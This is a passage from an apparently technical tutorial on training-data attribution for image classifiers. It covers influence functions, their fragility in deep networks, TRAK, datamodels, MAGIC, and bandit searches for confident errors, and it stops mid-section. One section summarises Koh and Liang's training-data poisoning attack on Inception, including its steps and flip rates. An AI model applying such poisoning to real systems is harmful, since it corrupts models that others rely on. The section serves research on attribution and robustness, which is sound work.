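Damping also affects how much each part of a gradient counts. Klochkov and Liu write a gradient as a sum of components in different directions, each with its own curvature $\lambda_j$. With damping $\lambda$, applying the damped inverse multiplies each component by $\lambda/(\lambda_j + \lambda)$ relative to one in a perfectly flat direction. The largest curvature in their ResNet-18 is about 270, so with a damping of 5, the component in that direction gets 1.8% of the weight of one in a flat direction. Many training examples tend to have large gradients in high-curvature directions, so the inverse gives less weight to what most images have in common and more to what few of them share.

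Approximating the curvature layer by layer makes influence functions faster to compute but less accurate. The best-known method, EK-FAC, builds each layer's matrix from the statistics of its inputs and gradients. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) recommend it for large models in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* because it needs no long iteration, but its assumptions fit convolutional layers poorly. Wang and colleagues started with EK-FAC and refined the result with a few hundred steps of the series. They scored each method by how well it predicted the ranking of outcomes across networks trained on random halves of the data. On a small ResNet for CIFAR-10, the score was 0.6 with the refinement and averaging over several trained networks, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. Hong and colleagues also found that closer approximations to the Hessian gave better influence scores, though only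 in small fully connected networks trained on 8-by-8-pixel images of digits.

### Predicted and actual changes

Koh and Liang tested their influence estimates by deleting training examples, retraining the model and comparing the actual change in loss on a test image with the predicted change. They first tested a logistic regression with 7,840 weights, trained on 55,000 MNIST digits, which fits the method's assumptions. The predicted changes were close to the actual ones.

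Koh and Liang next tested the hinge loss of a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. The hinge loss is $\max(0, 1-s)$, where $s$ is the score for the correct class, so it falls in a straight line until $s = 1$ and then stays at zero. Its second derivative is zero on both sides of this corner and doesn't reflect how close an example is to it. As a result, the formula greatly overestimated the effect of deleting examples for an SVM that distinguished 1s from 7s. Koh and Liang then kept the trained weights but computed influence with a slightly rounded version of the hinge. On the 100 most influential training examples, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.95, and it was still 0.91 with a hundred times as much rounding. This matters for convolutional networks because ReLU has the same kind of corner.

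Only one test used a convolutional network, which had seven sets of convolutional layers but just 2,616 weights. Koh and Liang trained it on a tenth of MNIST because they had to retrain it often. Training had not converged after 500,000 steps, since another 500,000 lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. The Hessian also had directions without upward curvature, so they added damping of 0.01. Predicted and actual changes in loss still had a correlation of 0.86.

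That is a strong result for a network that breaks two of the assumptions. However, the correlation doesn't measure whether the predictions are the right size. It would be 1 even if every prediction were half the true change. The estimates are therefore better suited to ranking training images than to forecasting the effect of deleting one. ResNet-18 has about four thousand times as many weights as this network, and later researchers doubt that the agreement extends to networks of that size. One reason, which *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) points out, is that the Hessians of such large networks have no inverse.

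### How photographs of dogs helped to identify a fish

Two classifiers that give the same correct answer may have learned it from different images. To show this, Koh and Liang trained two models on 900 photographs of dogs and 900 of fish from ImageNet. One was an SVM on raw pixels. The other was Inception v3, a deep convolutional network already trained on ImageNet. They froze every layer except the last, so training amounted to fitting a logistic regression to the embeddings. They then picked a photograph of a fish that both models classified correctly.

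For the SVM, training images had less influence the farther they were from the test image in pixel distance, and distant images had almost none. Nearby fish images were mostly helpful and nearby dog images mostly harmful. This SVM compares images with a function that shrinks rapidly with pixel distance, so the result mainly confirms that the influence estimates behave sensibly and reveals little new about the model.

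Inception's influences depended much less on pixel distance than the SVM's did. Koh and Liang took its two most helpful training images as a sign that the network had learned the distinctive look of clownfish, while the SVM's two resembled the test image only superficially. With Inception, both fish and dogs could be helpful or harmful, and some of the most helpful images were dogs that the network treated as very different from the test fish.

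The formula shows how a dog can help. Let $\phi$ be the embedding of a training image and $y$ its label, $+1$ for a fish and $-1$ for a dog. For logistic regression, the influence becomes

$$-\,y_{\text{test}}\,y\;\,\sigma(-y_{\text{test}}\theta^\top \phi_{\text{test}})\;\,\sigma(-y\,\theta^\top \phi)\;\,\phi_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1}\phi$$

Each $\sigma$ factor is again the probability of the wrong label, so training images for which this probability is high have more influence. The last factor measures how similar the embeddings are after the Hessian has adjusted for what the other images have in common. A training image of a dog makes a test image of a fish harder to recognise if this similarity is positive, and easier if it is negative.

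Suppose a network has one feature for orange and one for stripes, and most orange animals in the training set are striped fish. Training on an orange dog without stripes makes the top layer give orange less weight as evidence for a fish. Training then has to put more weight on stripes to keep classifying the striped orange fish correctly, which makes a striped fish of another colour easier to recognise. The dog helps because it separates two features that usually occur together. Comparing embeddings alone would miss this, since the dog and the fish of another colour share neither feature.

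The comparison covers only one test photograph, and the remark about clownfish is Koh and Liang's interpretation of two images. Influence estimates identify influential training images but do not show which property of an image mattered.

### Changing a training image instead of deleting it

A second formula covers small changes to a training image's pixels. Changing $x$ to $x + \delta$ is the same as deleting the old image and adding the new one, each with weight $1/n$. The shift in the weights therefore depends on the difference between the gradients for the two images. For a small $\delta$, that difference is $\nabla_x \nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)\,\delta$, where $\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L$ records how the gradient changes with each pixel value. The influence of a perturbation is then

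$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{pert}}(z,z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_x \nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

$\mathcal{I}_{\text{pert}}$ is a list with one number per pixel value. Changing the training image by $\delta$ changes the test loss by about $\frac{1}{n}\mathcal{I}_{\text{pert}}\,\delta$. In the example with four numbers, $\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L$ is −1, so the influence of changing the 10 is $-(2)(1)(-1) = 2$. Raising it to 10.4 should increase the test loss by $2 \times 0.4 / 4 = 0.2$. The estimate moves to 4.1, and the loss rises by 0.205. The approximation is much better here than for deletion because the change is small.

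Koh and Liang used this formula to attack the Inception classifier through its training data. They moved every pixel value of a training image a small step in the direction that raised the loss on a chosen test image. They then pulled the pixels back so that the image still rounded to the same 8-bit values as the original and would look identical on a screen. After retraining the top layer, they repeated the process, up to 100 times in all. The procedure resembles PGD but changes a training image.

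Before the attack, the classifier was right on 591 of 600 test images. Koh and Liang attacked those 591 one at a time, with a separate altered training set for each. The table shows the share of these correct predictions they could flip.

| Training images altered, out of 1,800 | Correct predictions flipped |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57% (335 of 591) |
| 2 | 77% |
| 10 | all but one |

One altered training image could also affect many predictions. The researchers took 30 photographs of the first author's dog in various poses and settings, then altered a single training image to raise the classifier's average loss on them. The change was invisible, but it made the classifier mistake 16 of the 30 photographs for fish.

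The altered training image contained both a dog and a fish. The model was least confident on this image, giving the correct label a probability of 77%, while the next lowest was 90%. The $\sigma$ factor is 0.23 for this image and 0.10 for the next, so the ambiguous image has more than twice the influence if all else is equal. Koh and Liang found that ambiguous and mislabelled training images made good targets in general, and they also used influence to find wrong labels.

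The frozen layers, which turn pixels into embeddings, account for much of the attack's success. In pixel space, the altered images moved by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class, but in embedding space they moved by about the full corresponding distance. The frozen layers magnified an invisible change roughly a hundredfold in relative terms. Ordinary adversarial examples exploit the same sensitivity to small pixel changes.

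The attack also tended to move an image's embedding in directions in which the other training images vary little. Few of those images constrain the top layer's weights in these directions, so the layer can overfit the altered image, which changes its prediction on the test image. Koh and Liang expected the attack to become harder with more training data. They retrained only the top layer, so the experiment doesn't establish that one altered image could have as much effect on a network that learns all its layers from the data, because that network might learn a different embedding.

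Saving an altered image as an ordinary image file would erase the attack, because its pixels round to the same 8-bit values as the original's. An attacker would have to supply unrounded pixel values to the training program. Someone who could only contribute image files would need to make larger changes, though these might still be hard to see.

Koh and Liang's attack leaves the test image unchanged and alters its prediction by changing the weights the network learns, although Zhang and Zhu list the work with attacks that alter the input image. A high success rate shows how much a prediction depends on a few training images, but it doesn't measure the test image's distance from the decision boundary.

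### Four children in a hospital dataset

Koh and Liang's clearest example of tracing errors to their source uses patient records rather than images. They trained a logistic regression to predict whether diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. The data described about 20,000 patients from more than 100 American hospitals, using 127 features such as age, sex and length of stay. Of the 24 children under ten, 3 had been readmitted. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the 21 who had not, so that 3 of the remaining 4 children had been readmitted. The model trained on the altered data misclassified many children in the test set.

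Looking for unusually large weights in the model would not have alerted a developer to the missing children, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the one marking a patient as a child. Koh and Liang instead picked one misclassified child at random and computed the influence of every training patient on that prediction. The four children in the training set each had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential patient. The three who had been readmitted were strongly harmful to the prediction, and the one who had not was strongly helpful. Applying the second formula to these four patients showed that the feature marking them as children accounted for much of their influence.

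The Hessian explains why so few patients mattered so much. In a logistic regression, each patient contributes at most a quarter of the squared feature value to the curvature for that feature's weight. If the feature is 1 for four children and 0 for everyone else, the curvature averaged over 20,000 patients is at most $\frac{4}{20{,}000} \times \frac{1}{4} = 0.00005$, before adding any penalty on large weights. With so little curvature, each child can change the weight a lot.

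The test was easy in some respects, because the model was linear, the fault was severe and deliberate, and the four training examples responsible shared a named feature. With photographs, a person would have to work out what the most influential images have in common. Someone also had to find a misclassified child before the search could start.

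## How far influence estimates can be trusted in deep networks

Koh and Liang compared influence estimates with actual retraining on only one convolutional network, which had 2,616 weights. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, repeated the comparison on networks with up to 25.5 million weights and found much weaker agreement on most of them.

The team first tested Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers with four measurements each. The networks were small enough to compute the Hessian exactly, so errors from approximating its inverse could not explain a mismatch. The team measured agreement between estimated and actual influence with the Spearman correlation, which compares only the rankings of two sets of values. For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. Widening the hidden layer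 from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and increasing the depth to eight layers also lowered it considerably. The loss curved more sharply in the deeper networks, which the team thinks made the formula's straight-line approximation less accurate.

For image networks, the team took the test image with the highest loss and the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence on it. They removed the 40 one at a time, each time continuing training from the finished weights for 6% of the original number of steps. The table gives the Spearman correlations between the estimated and actual changes in loss.

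| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

The estimates got worse as network size increased on MNIST, but the pattern was less consistent on CIFAR-10. Weight decay doesn't always help, since the CIFAR-10 estimates were better without it for three of the five networks. The quality of the estimates also depends on the test image. For a CIFAR-10 image with a typical loss, the correlation for ResNet-50 with weight decay was 0.09.

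Small differences in the table mean little, because each figure comes from one test image and 40 training images. Two unrelated rankings of 40 items typically have a correlation of about 0.16, positive or negative. In a separate experiment with the small CNN, correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images. The estimates in that experiment matched retraining well for the 100 most influential training images, but much less closely for 100 images with low influence scores.

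### When retraining is also unreliable

On ImageNet, Basu and colleagues found correlations below 0.15 between the estimated and measured effects of deleting a training image, for both of the test images they tried. But this doesn't establish that the estimates were wrong. The training set has 1.2 million images, so deleting one changes the average loss very little. The team measured the effect by deleting an image and training for two more passes through the data. Two more passes with all the images present lowered the loss on one test image by 0.679 and raised it on the other by 0.066, so the extra training could easily hide the effect of deleting a single image. The team suggested deleting groups of images instead.

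Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times with different random initial weights. They found no significant effect of depth or width and attributed the earlier result to a lack of repetition. But they computed influence only for the last layer's weights, and every hidden layer in their depth experiment had five units. Adding layers therefore never added weights to the calculation, so the experiment was a weak test of depth. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the estimates got much worse as network size increased.

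Epifano and colleagues also criticised the usual tests of influence estimates. In one example, two networks both had a Spearman correlation of about 0.85 between estimated and actual changes, although the estimates for one of them were far from the actual values. That matters little to someone who only wants a ranking. A more serious problem is that the test loss of an MNIST network jumped sharply during retraining, which suggests that the network had left its original minimum, while the influence formula assumes that it stays there. They concluded that the faulty tests don't prove influence estimates uninformative, though the estimates may still be inaccurate.

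### The proximal Bregman response

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, agreed that influence estimates often fail to match retraining and looked for what they do match. They divided the mismatch into five parts:

1. Retraining from scratch starts at the initial weights, while the formula describes a move from the trained weights. A deep network has many minima, so the two can end in different places.
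2. Damping keeps the estimated weights close to the trained ones, which ordinary retraining doesn't do.
3. Training usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum, so retraining also includes the effect of training for longer.
4. The formula assumes that the weights move in a straight line as an example loses weight.
5. The program only approximates the inverse Hessian.

The earlier example with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 illustrates the third part. Suppose training stops at an estimate of 3 instead of 4. Further training without the 10 lowers the estimate to 2, a change of −1. But further training on all four numbers would have raised it to 4, so deleting the 10 changes the result by −2. The influence formula gives −1.75, which is closer to −2 than the −1 from retraining is.

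In the team's experiments, the first three parts caused most of the mismatch. Bae and colleagues therefore defined a new target that includes those three differences by design. Let $\theta^s$ be the trained weights, whether or not training has finished, and let $f(\theta,x_i)$ be the network's scores for training image $x_i$. The proximal Bregman response to deleting example $z$ is the set of weights $\theta$ that minimises

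$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n D_i\big(f(\theta,x_i),\,f(\theta^s,x_i)\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}L(z,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2$$

The first term penalises changes to the network's predictions on the training images. $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the loss at the new scores lies above a straight-line extrapolation from the old ones:

$$D_i(u,u^s) = L_i(u) - L_i(u^s) - \nabla L_i(u^s)^\top(u-u^s)$$

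For the usual classification loss, the correct label cancels out, leaving $\sum_k p^s_k \log(p^s_k/p_k)$, where $p^s$ are the old probabilities and $p$ the new ones. If the network gave "cat" a probability of 0.8 and "dog" 0.2, a change to 0.7 and 0.3 makes this sum about 0.026, whichever answer is correct. The first term therefore preserves the network's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

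The second term cancels the share of $z$ in the training loss and so favors weights that fit $z$ less well. The third keeps the weights near $\theta^s$ and has the same effect as damping. Without the second term, $\theta^s$ is already the best solution, even if training stopped early. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, derive the rate at which the solution moves as $z$ loses weight, which is exactly the influence formula with damping and the Gauss–Newton matrix in place of the Hessian.

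Bae and colleagues tested how well this holds when an example is deleted completely. They trained networks on a tenth of MNIST, deleted random training images one at a time and compared the influence estimates with three kinds of outcome. The table gives the Spearman correlations for the change in test loss.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from trained weights | Proximal Bregman response |
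|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The estimates match the new target far better than they match retraining. Their correlations with retraining are lower than many that Basu's team found, but Basu's team deleted the most influential images. Deleting a random image usually has a smaller effect, which is harder to distinguish from training noise.

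The proximal Bregman response is useful for finding the training images that support a particular answer of an existing network, and Bae and colleagues also used it to find wrong labels. It doesn't predict what a new network trained without those images will do. The new network may learn the same cue from other images, whereas the objective above holds the other predictions nearly fixed.

### Deleting a group of images

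A wrong cue usually comes from many training images, so removing it means deleting a group. The simplest estimate adds up the influences of the individual images. Suppose that the group $U$ makes up a share $p$ of the training set and that its average gradient and Hessian are $g_U$ and $H_U$. If the loss is exactly quadratic, deleting the group shifts the weights by

$$\Delta = (H-pH_U)^{-1}\,p\,g_U = pH^{-1}g_U + p^2H^{-1}H_UH^{-1}g_U + \dots$$

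The first term is the sum of the individual influences and ignores the curvature lost when the group is removed. If the group supplies a share $q$ of the curvature in some direction, the first term gives only a fraction $1-q$ of the true shift in that direction. Adding the second term raises this fraction to $1-q^2$.

| Group's share of the curvature | First-order estimate | Second-order estimate |
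|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% of the true shift | 99.99% |
| 20% | 80% | 96% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 90% | 10% | 19% |

A small group of training examples can still supply a large share of the curvature. In the hospital dataset, four children supplied all the data's curvature for the weight on the feature that marked a patient as a child. Images that share a rare cue may do the same, so first-order estimates can be least accurate for the groups that a developer most wants to remove.

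In 2020, Basu, You and Feizi proposed a second-order correction for groups of training examples. Epifano and colleagues describe its results as promising but warn that the extra term adds computation and that choosing the best group is also computationally demanding. Deep networks also depart from the quadratic case. When Bae and colleagues removed larger shares of the training set, the error from the linear approximation rose sharply, and the gap between retraining from scratch and retraining from the trained weights grew.

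### Training thousands of networks

Feldman and Zhang (2020) avoided the formula by training thousands of networks, each on a random part of the training set. For every training image, they compared the networks that had seen it with those that had not:

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[\text{correct on } x_i \mid i \text{ included}] - \Pr[\text{correct on } x_i \mid i \text{ excluded}]$$

If 90% of the networks trained on an image classify it correctly, but only 20% of the others do, the image's memorisation score is 0.7. A training image's influence on a test image is the same difference, measured on the test image. Each network provides evidence about every image, but the estimates are noisy. With 1,000 networks in each group and probabilities near one half, the standard error is about 0.02, so an influence of 0.01 can't be distinguished from noise.

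Feldman and Zhang found that networks memorised many atypical images as well as mislabelled ones. Leaving out the memorised images lowered test accuracy more than leaving out the same number of random ones. Some rare training images helped networks classify test images of the same rare kind, often near-duplicates. A single image in a large dataset can therefore strongly affect a few predictions while having almost no effect on average. A high memorisation score is also not enough reason to delete an image as a labelling error.

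Datamodels, which Ilyas and other co-authors introduced in 2022, also use networks trained on random subsets. Let $f_j$ be the output for one test image from the network trained on subset $S_j$, and let $\mathbf{1}_{S_j}$ be a list with a 1 for each training image in the subset and a 0 for each of the rest. A linear regression finds one score $\beta_i$ per training image:

$$\min_\beta \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m\big(\beta^\top\mathbf{1}_{S_j}-f_j\big)^2+\lambda\|\beta\|_1$$

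The penalty is used to push most scores to zero, because a test image usually depends on only a few training images. Accurate scores may require tens or even hundreds of thousands of training runs (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023, *TRAK*).

### A common score

Park and colleagues also proposed the linear datamodeling score, which measures how well a method predicts the results of retraining:

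1. Choose many random subsets of the training set and train networks on each.
2. For a given test image, predict each subset's output by adding up the method's scores for the training images in it.
3. Compute the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual outputs.
4. Average the correlations over the test images.

A score of 1 means the method ranks the subsets perfectly, and random influence estimates score about 0. Park and colleagues used 100 subsets, each containing half of the training set, and averaged over five networks per subset to reduce the noise from random training. The effect of changing many images at once is easier to measure than the effect of removing one image in leave-one-out retraining. But the score doesn't show whether the method correctly estimates the effect of any one image, and scores for different subset sizes are not directly comparable.

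### Cheaper approximations

TracIn adds up effects during training. If the network takes a step on training image $z$ with learning rate $\eta_t$, the loss on a test image falls by roughly $\eta_t$ times the dot product of the two images' gradients. As Barez and colleagues describe it, the practical version sums this quantity over a set $C$ of saved copies of the network:

$$\text{TracIn}(z,z_{\text{test}})=\sum_{t\in C}\eta_t\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\theta^t)^\top\nabla L(z,\theta^t)$$

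A positive score means that $z$ helped, which is the opposite of Koh and Liang's sign convention. TracIn doesn't require training to have reached a minimum and doesn't use a Hessian, but it misses what happens between the saved copies of the model and doesn't adjust for what most training images have in common.

TRAK turns the network into a simpler model for which good influence estimates exist. It treats the network's output as a linear function of its weights near their trained values, so each image's gradient acts as its list of features. Multiplying each gradient by a random matrix shortens it to a manageable length while roughly preserving the dot products. Let $\phi(z)$ be the shortened gradient for a test image and $\Phi$ the matrix of those for the training images. The scores from one network are then

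$$\tau(z)=\phi(z)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^\top Q$$

The diagonal matrix $Q$ holds the probability of a wrong answer on each training image, which also appears in the influence formula for logistic regression. TRAK averages these parts over several networks trained on random subsets and sets small scores to zero. Its linear datamodeling scores were comparable to those of datamodels, and it used over 100 times less computation on average. It was also much more accurate than TracIn and earlier influence estimates.

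*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that TRAK's linear approximation introduces a substantial error but still separates highly influential images from uninfluential ones. Compressing the gradients too much can destroy this separation. The analysis assumes fewer weights than training examples, so it doesn't fully cover most modern image networks.

*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) reports that TRAK can produce informative scores from untrained networks with random weights, including a ResNet-9 on two CIFAR-10 classes. Some of the information in the scores must therefore come from the images and the network's design, so informative scores don't prove that the method has identified what a particular network learned.

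### Following the whole training run

Two training runs on the same images can produce different networks because the initial weights and data order are random. Earlier methods predict how the average run would change. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) fixes all the random choices and predicts how one particular network would have changed.

MAGIC computes the exact derivative of a test image's loss with respect to the weight of each training image. It works backwards through the training steps from the finished network. At each step, it loads the network's earlier state and the batch of images used, then computes how the weights of those images affected the final loss. Summing these contributions over all steps gives each training image's influence on the test image. The method doesn't need an inverse Hessian, and the network doesn't need to have reached a minimum of the training loss.

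On a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, MAGIC had a linear datamodeling score of 0.96 when random subsets omitted 1% of the training images, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. It also predicted the size of the change in loss, which the earlier methods got wrong by orders of magnitude. Part of the gap arises because those methods were designed to predict average behaviour. Wang's refinement of EK-FAC had reached a score of 0.6 for average behaviour on a small CIFAR-10 network with half of the training images missing.

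MAGIC became less accurate as the subsets omitted more images, up to 20%. Its derivative is exact, so the remaining error comes from assuming that the effect of removing a group of images is linear, as any first-order estimate does. The method also requires smooth training, in which doubling a small change to an image's weight roughly doubles the effect. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred preliminary training steps fixed this, but MAGIC can't measure the influence of images during those steps.

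### What accuracy costs

The main methods divide their computation differently between preparation and individual test images.

| Method | Training required | Cost of another test image |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | one run with saved copies | its gradient at each copy |
| Feldman and Zhang | thousands of runs | running the saved networks on it |
| Datamodels | up to hundreds of thousands of runs | running the saved networks and one regression |
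| TRAK | a handful of runs | its gradient in each network |
| MAGIC | one repeatable run | 3–5 times the cost of training |

For a single CIFAR-10 test image, MAGIC took 15 minutes on one A100 GPU, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. The running times of TRAK and EK-FAC barely grow with more test images, so MAGIC loses its speed advantage between 20 and 100 images. Explaining all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with MAGIC would take about 104 days on the same GPU.

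*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) reduces this computation by estimating the influences for many test images from a smaller number of backward passes through training. On a ResNet-9 with CIFAR-10, with 1% of the training data removed, its method SPELL outperformed the other computationally practical methods once the number of passes reached a fifth of the number of test images. For 500 test images, that means 100 passes instead of 500. If each pass takes as much compute as in MAGIC, 100 passes still take 300 to 500 times as much compute as training the network once. All the methods compared became less accurate as the number of test images grew.

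These results come from a small network trained on small images. Barez and colleagues still list computation, memory and differences between training runs as obstacles to using training-data attribution on the largest models. A developer with an ImageNet network can use TRAK to select training images for inspection, but must still train new networks without a suspicious group of images to confirm that the group caused an error.

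## Searching for confident mistakes with a limited number of labels

Influence estimates start from a prediction that someone already knows is wrong. A developer with a new collection of unlabelled images has no list of such predictions, and checking every image by hand may cost too much. A common shortcut is to have people label only the images on which the network is least confident. This finds many low-confidence errors, called known unknowns, but misses high-confidence errors, called unknown unknowns. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* gives the example of a system that sends a photograph to a person only when the model has low confidence about whether it shows a cat, so nobody checks the photographs that the model misclassifies with high confidence.

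### Paying people to find errors

*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) turned the search into a paid game. The classifiers flagged web pages with hate speech or adult content so that companies could avoid advertising on them. Less than 0.1% of web pages contain hate speech. If a classifier correctly labels 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones, a tester has to inspect about 20,000 random pages to find one hateful page that it labeled harmless. The same sample contains about 1,000 false alarms.

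Attenberg and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to submit web addresses that the classifier would get wrong. Workers earned one cent for every five addresses and up to 50 cents for each classifier error they found. Trusted judges decided what each page contained.

The team revised the rules several times. At first, workers waited minutes or hours to learn whether they had succeeded, so the team began showing them the classifier's answer immediately. Workers then mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier flagged, because those are easy to find, and some sent in random addresses and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The team therefore set separate tasks for finding missed pages and finding false alarms. It also paid a larger bonus when the classifier was more confident in its wrong answer.

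For comparison, people inspected pages drawn at random in equal numbers from each band of confidence scores. A sample drawn this way usually contains more errors than a plain random sample.

| Classifier | Errors among sampled pages | Errors among submitted pages |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 16% | over 25% |
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |

In a quarter of the errors from the game, the classifier had called an offensive page harmless with 100% confidence. Most errors in the samples were near misses. The percentages don't measure how much work each method takes, though, because a worker may look at many pages before submitting one, while an inspector labels every page in the sample.

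The errors from the game also followed patterns that a model could learn. The team trained a new model only on these errors, and it could tell missed pages from false alarms fairly well on pages held back from training. But a model trained on errors from the game did poorly on errors from the samples, and vice versa, so the two methods exposed different weaknesses. Ipeirotis later told the NYU Center for Data Science that people are much better than machines at thinking of examples that a dataset might be missing.

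### A search with a fixed budget

Workers in the game had to think of the candidates themselves. Lakkaraju and colleagues automated this part, so people only label the images that an algorithm selects. They call the source of these true labels the oracle, and the number of labels it may supply is the query budget $B$.

The user first chooses a critical class $c$, for which false positives are costly, and a confidence threshold. The search covers the unlabelled images that the classifier assigned to $c$ with a confidence above the threshold. Each query of an image $x$ earns the utility

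$$u(x) = \mathbb{1}[o(x) \neq c] - \gamma\,\text{cost}(x)$$

Here $o(x)$ is the true label, and the first term is 1 if the classifier was wrong and 0 otherwise. The cost of a label lies between 0 and 1 and is weighted by $\gamma$. The aim is to choose $B$ images with the highest total utility. In the image experiment, $\gamma$ was 0.2 and every label cost 1, so finding an error added 0.8 to the total and checking a correct prediction subtracted 0.2. When all labels cost the same, the total depends only on how many errors the search finds.

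The method assumes that errors from biased training data occur in clumps, like the white dogs in the team's toy case. It also assumes that the features available to the search can distinguish those clumps, even though the classifier didn't learn to use them properly. If the bias concerns fur colour but the search only has features for shape, finding one white dog doesn't help find the next, and no algorithm can do better than a blind search.

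### Dividing the images into partitions

The first stage groups images that have similar features and received similar confidence scores. A standard data-mining algorithm lists candidate patterns, each a combination of conditions such as "feature 12 is present and feature 40 is absent". A pattern $q$ covers all the images that meet its conditions, and it has the weight

$$g = (\lambda_1 g_1 + \lambda_3 g_3 + \lambda_5 g_5) - (\lambda_2 g_2 + \lambda_4 g_4)$$

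The constants $\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_5$ set the importance of five quantities:

- $g_1$ is the total distance between the features of the covered images and their average.
- $g_2$ is the total distance between those features and the averages of all the other patterns.
- $g_3$ is the total distance between the confidence scores of the covered images and their average.
- $g_4$ is the total distance between those scores and the average scores of all the other patterns.
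- $g_5$ is the number of conditions in the pattern.

A pattern therefore has a low weight if its images resemble one another, differ from the other images and have a short description. Choosing patterns that together cover every image at the lowest total weight is the weighted set cover problem, which no known algorithm solves both exactly and efficiently.

Lakkaraju and colleagues use a greedy algorithm that, at each step, picks the pattern that covers the most new images per unit of weight. It would pick a pattern that adds 30 images at a weight of 10 before one that adds 50 at a weight of 25. The algorithm stops when it has covered every image. If an image meets several chosen patterns, the algorithm assigns it to the one with the nearest average.

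For $N$ images, the total weight of the greedy solution is at most about $\ln N$ times the lowest possible. This guarantee is loose, since $\ln N$ is 6.9 for 1,000 images. It also requires positive weights, and the formula subtracts $g_2$ and $g_4$, so it applies only if the chosen constants keep every pattern's weight above zero.

### Choosing which partition to query

Images in the same partition aren't necessarily all errors or all correct, and nobody knows the share of errors in each partition at the start. The search has to divide its queries between partitions that have already yielded errors and partitions it has barely tried. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. The team's algorithm, Bandit for Unknown Unknowns, works as follows:

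1. Query one random image from each partition.
2. For each partition $i$, add its average utility so far, $\bar u_t(i)$, to a bonus for uncertainty, $b_t(i)$.
3. Query a random image from the partition with the highest sum, and remove that image from the partition.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out.

If $A_j$ is the partition queried at step $j$, the two quantities are

$$\bar u_t(i) = \frac{1}{N_t(i)}\sum_{j:\,A_j=i}\vartheta^i_{j,t}\,u(x_j), \qquad b_t(i) = \sqrt{\frac{2\log\sum_k N_t(k)}{N_t(i)}}$$

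where $\vartheta^i_{j,t}$ is a discount factor that gives older results less weight, and $N_t(i)$ is the sum of these factors for partition $i$. Without discounting, $N_t(i)$ is just the number of queries in the partition.

Suppose the algorithm has made 50 queries and ignores discounting. In one partition, 12 of 20 queries found errors, so the average utility is 0.40 and the bonus is 0.63. In another, one of five queries found an error, so the average utility is 0 and the bonus is 1.25. The sums are 1.03 and 1.25, so the algorithm queries the second partition next, even though the first has had three times the error rate.

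The discount factor reflects the fact that each query changes what is left in a partition. If partition $i$ starts with $n_i$ images and has had $q_i(t)$ queries by step $t$, then

$$\vartheta^i_{j,t} = \frac{n_i - q_i(t)}{n_i - q_i(j)}$$

The numerator is the number of images left now, and the denominator is the number left just after query $j$. In a partition of 10 images, five are left after five queries, compared with nine after the first, so the first reward has a weight of 5/9, or 0.56. In a partition of 40 images, the first reward's weight after five queries is still 35/39, or 0.90. The paper's prose inverts the ratio, which would give the first reward a weight of 9/5 in the smaller partition and make the oldest results count most. The equation fits the discount's stated purpose of giving recent results more weight.

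Even the correct version is questionable, because the algorithm draws images at random and the order of the results therefore contains no information about the images that remain. If one of the five queries in the partition of 10 found an error, the number of errors left is the same whether that query came first or last, but the discounted error rate is 0.15 if it came first and 0.27 if it came last.

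### The test on cats and dogs

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on three text datasets and on 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs. They used half of the photographs for training, keeping only black dogs and non-black cats. The critical class was "cat". The search covered test images classified as cats with a confidence above 0.65, and the labeling budget was 20% of those images.

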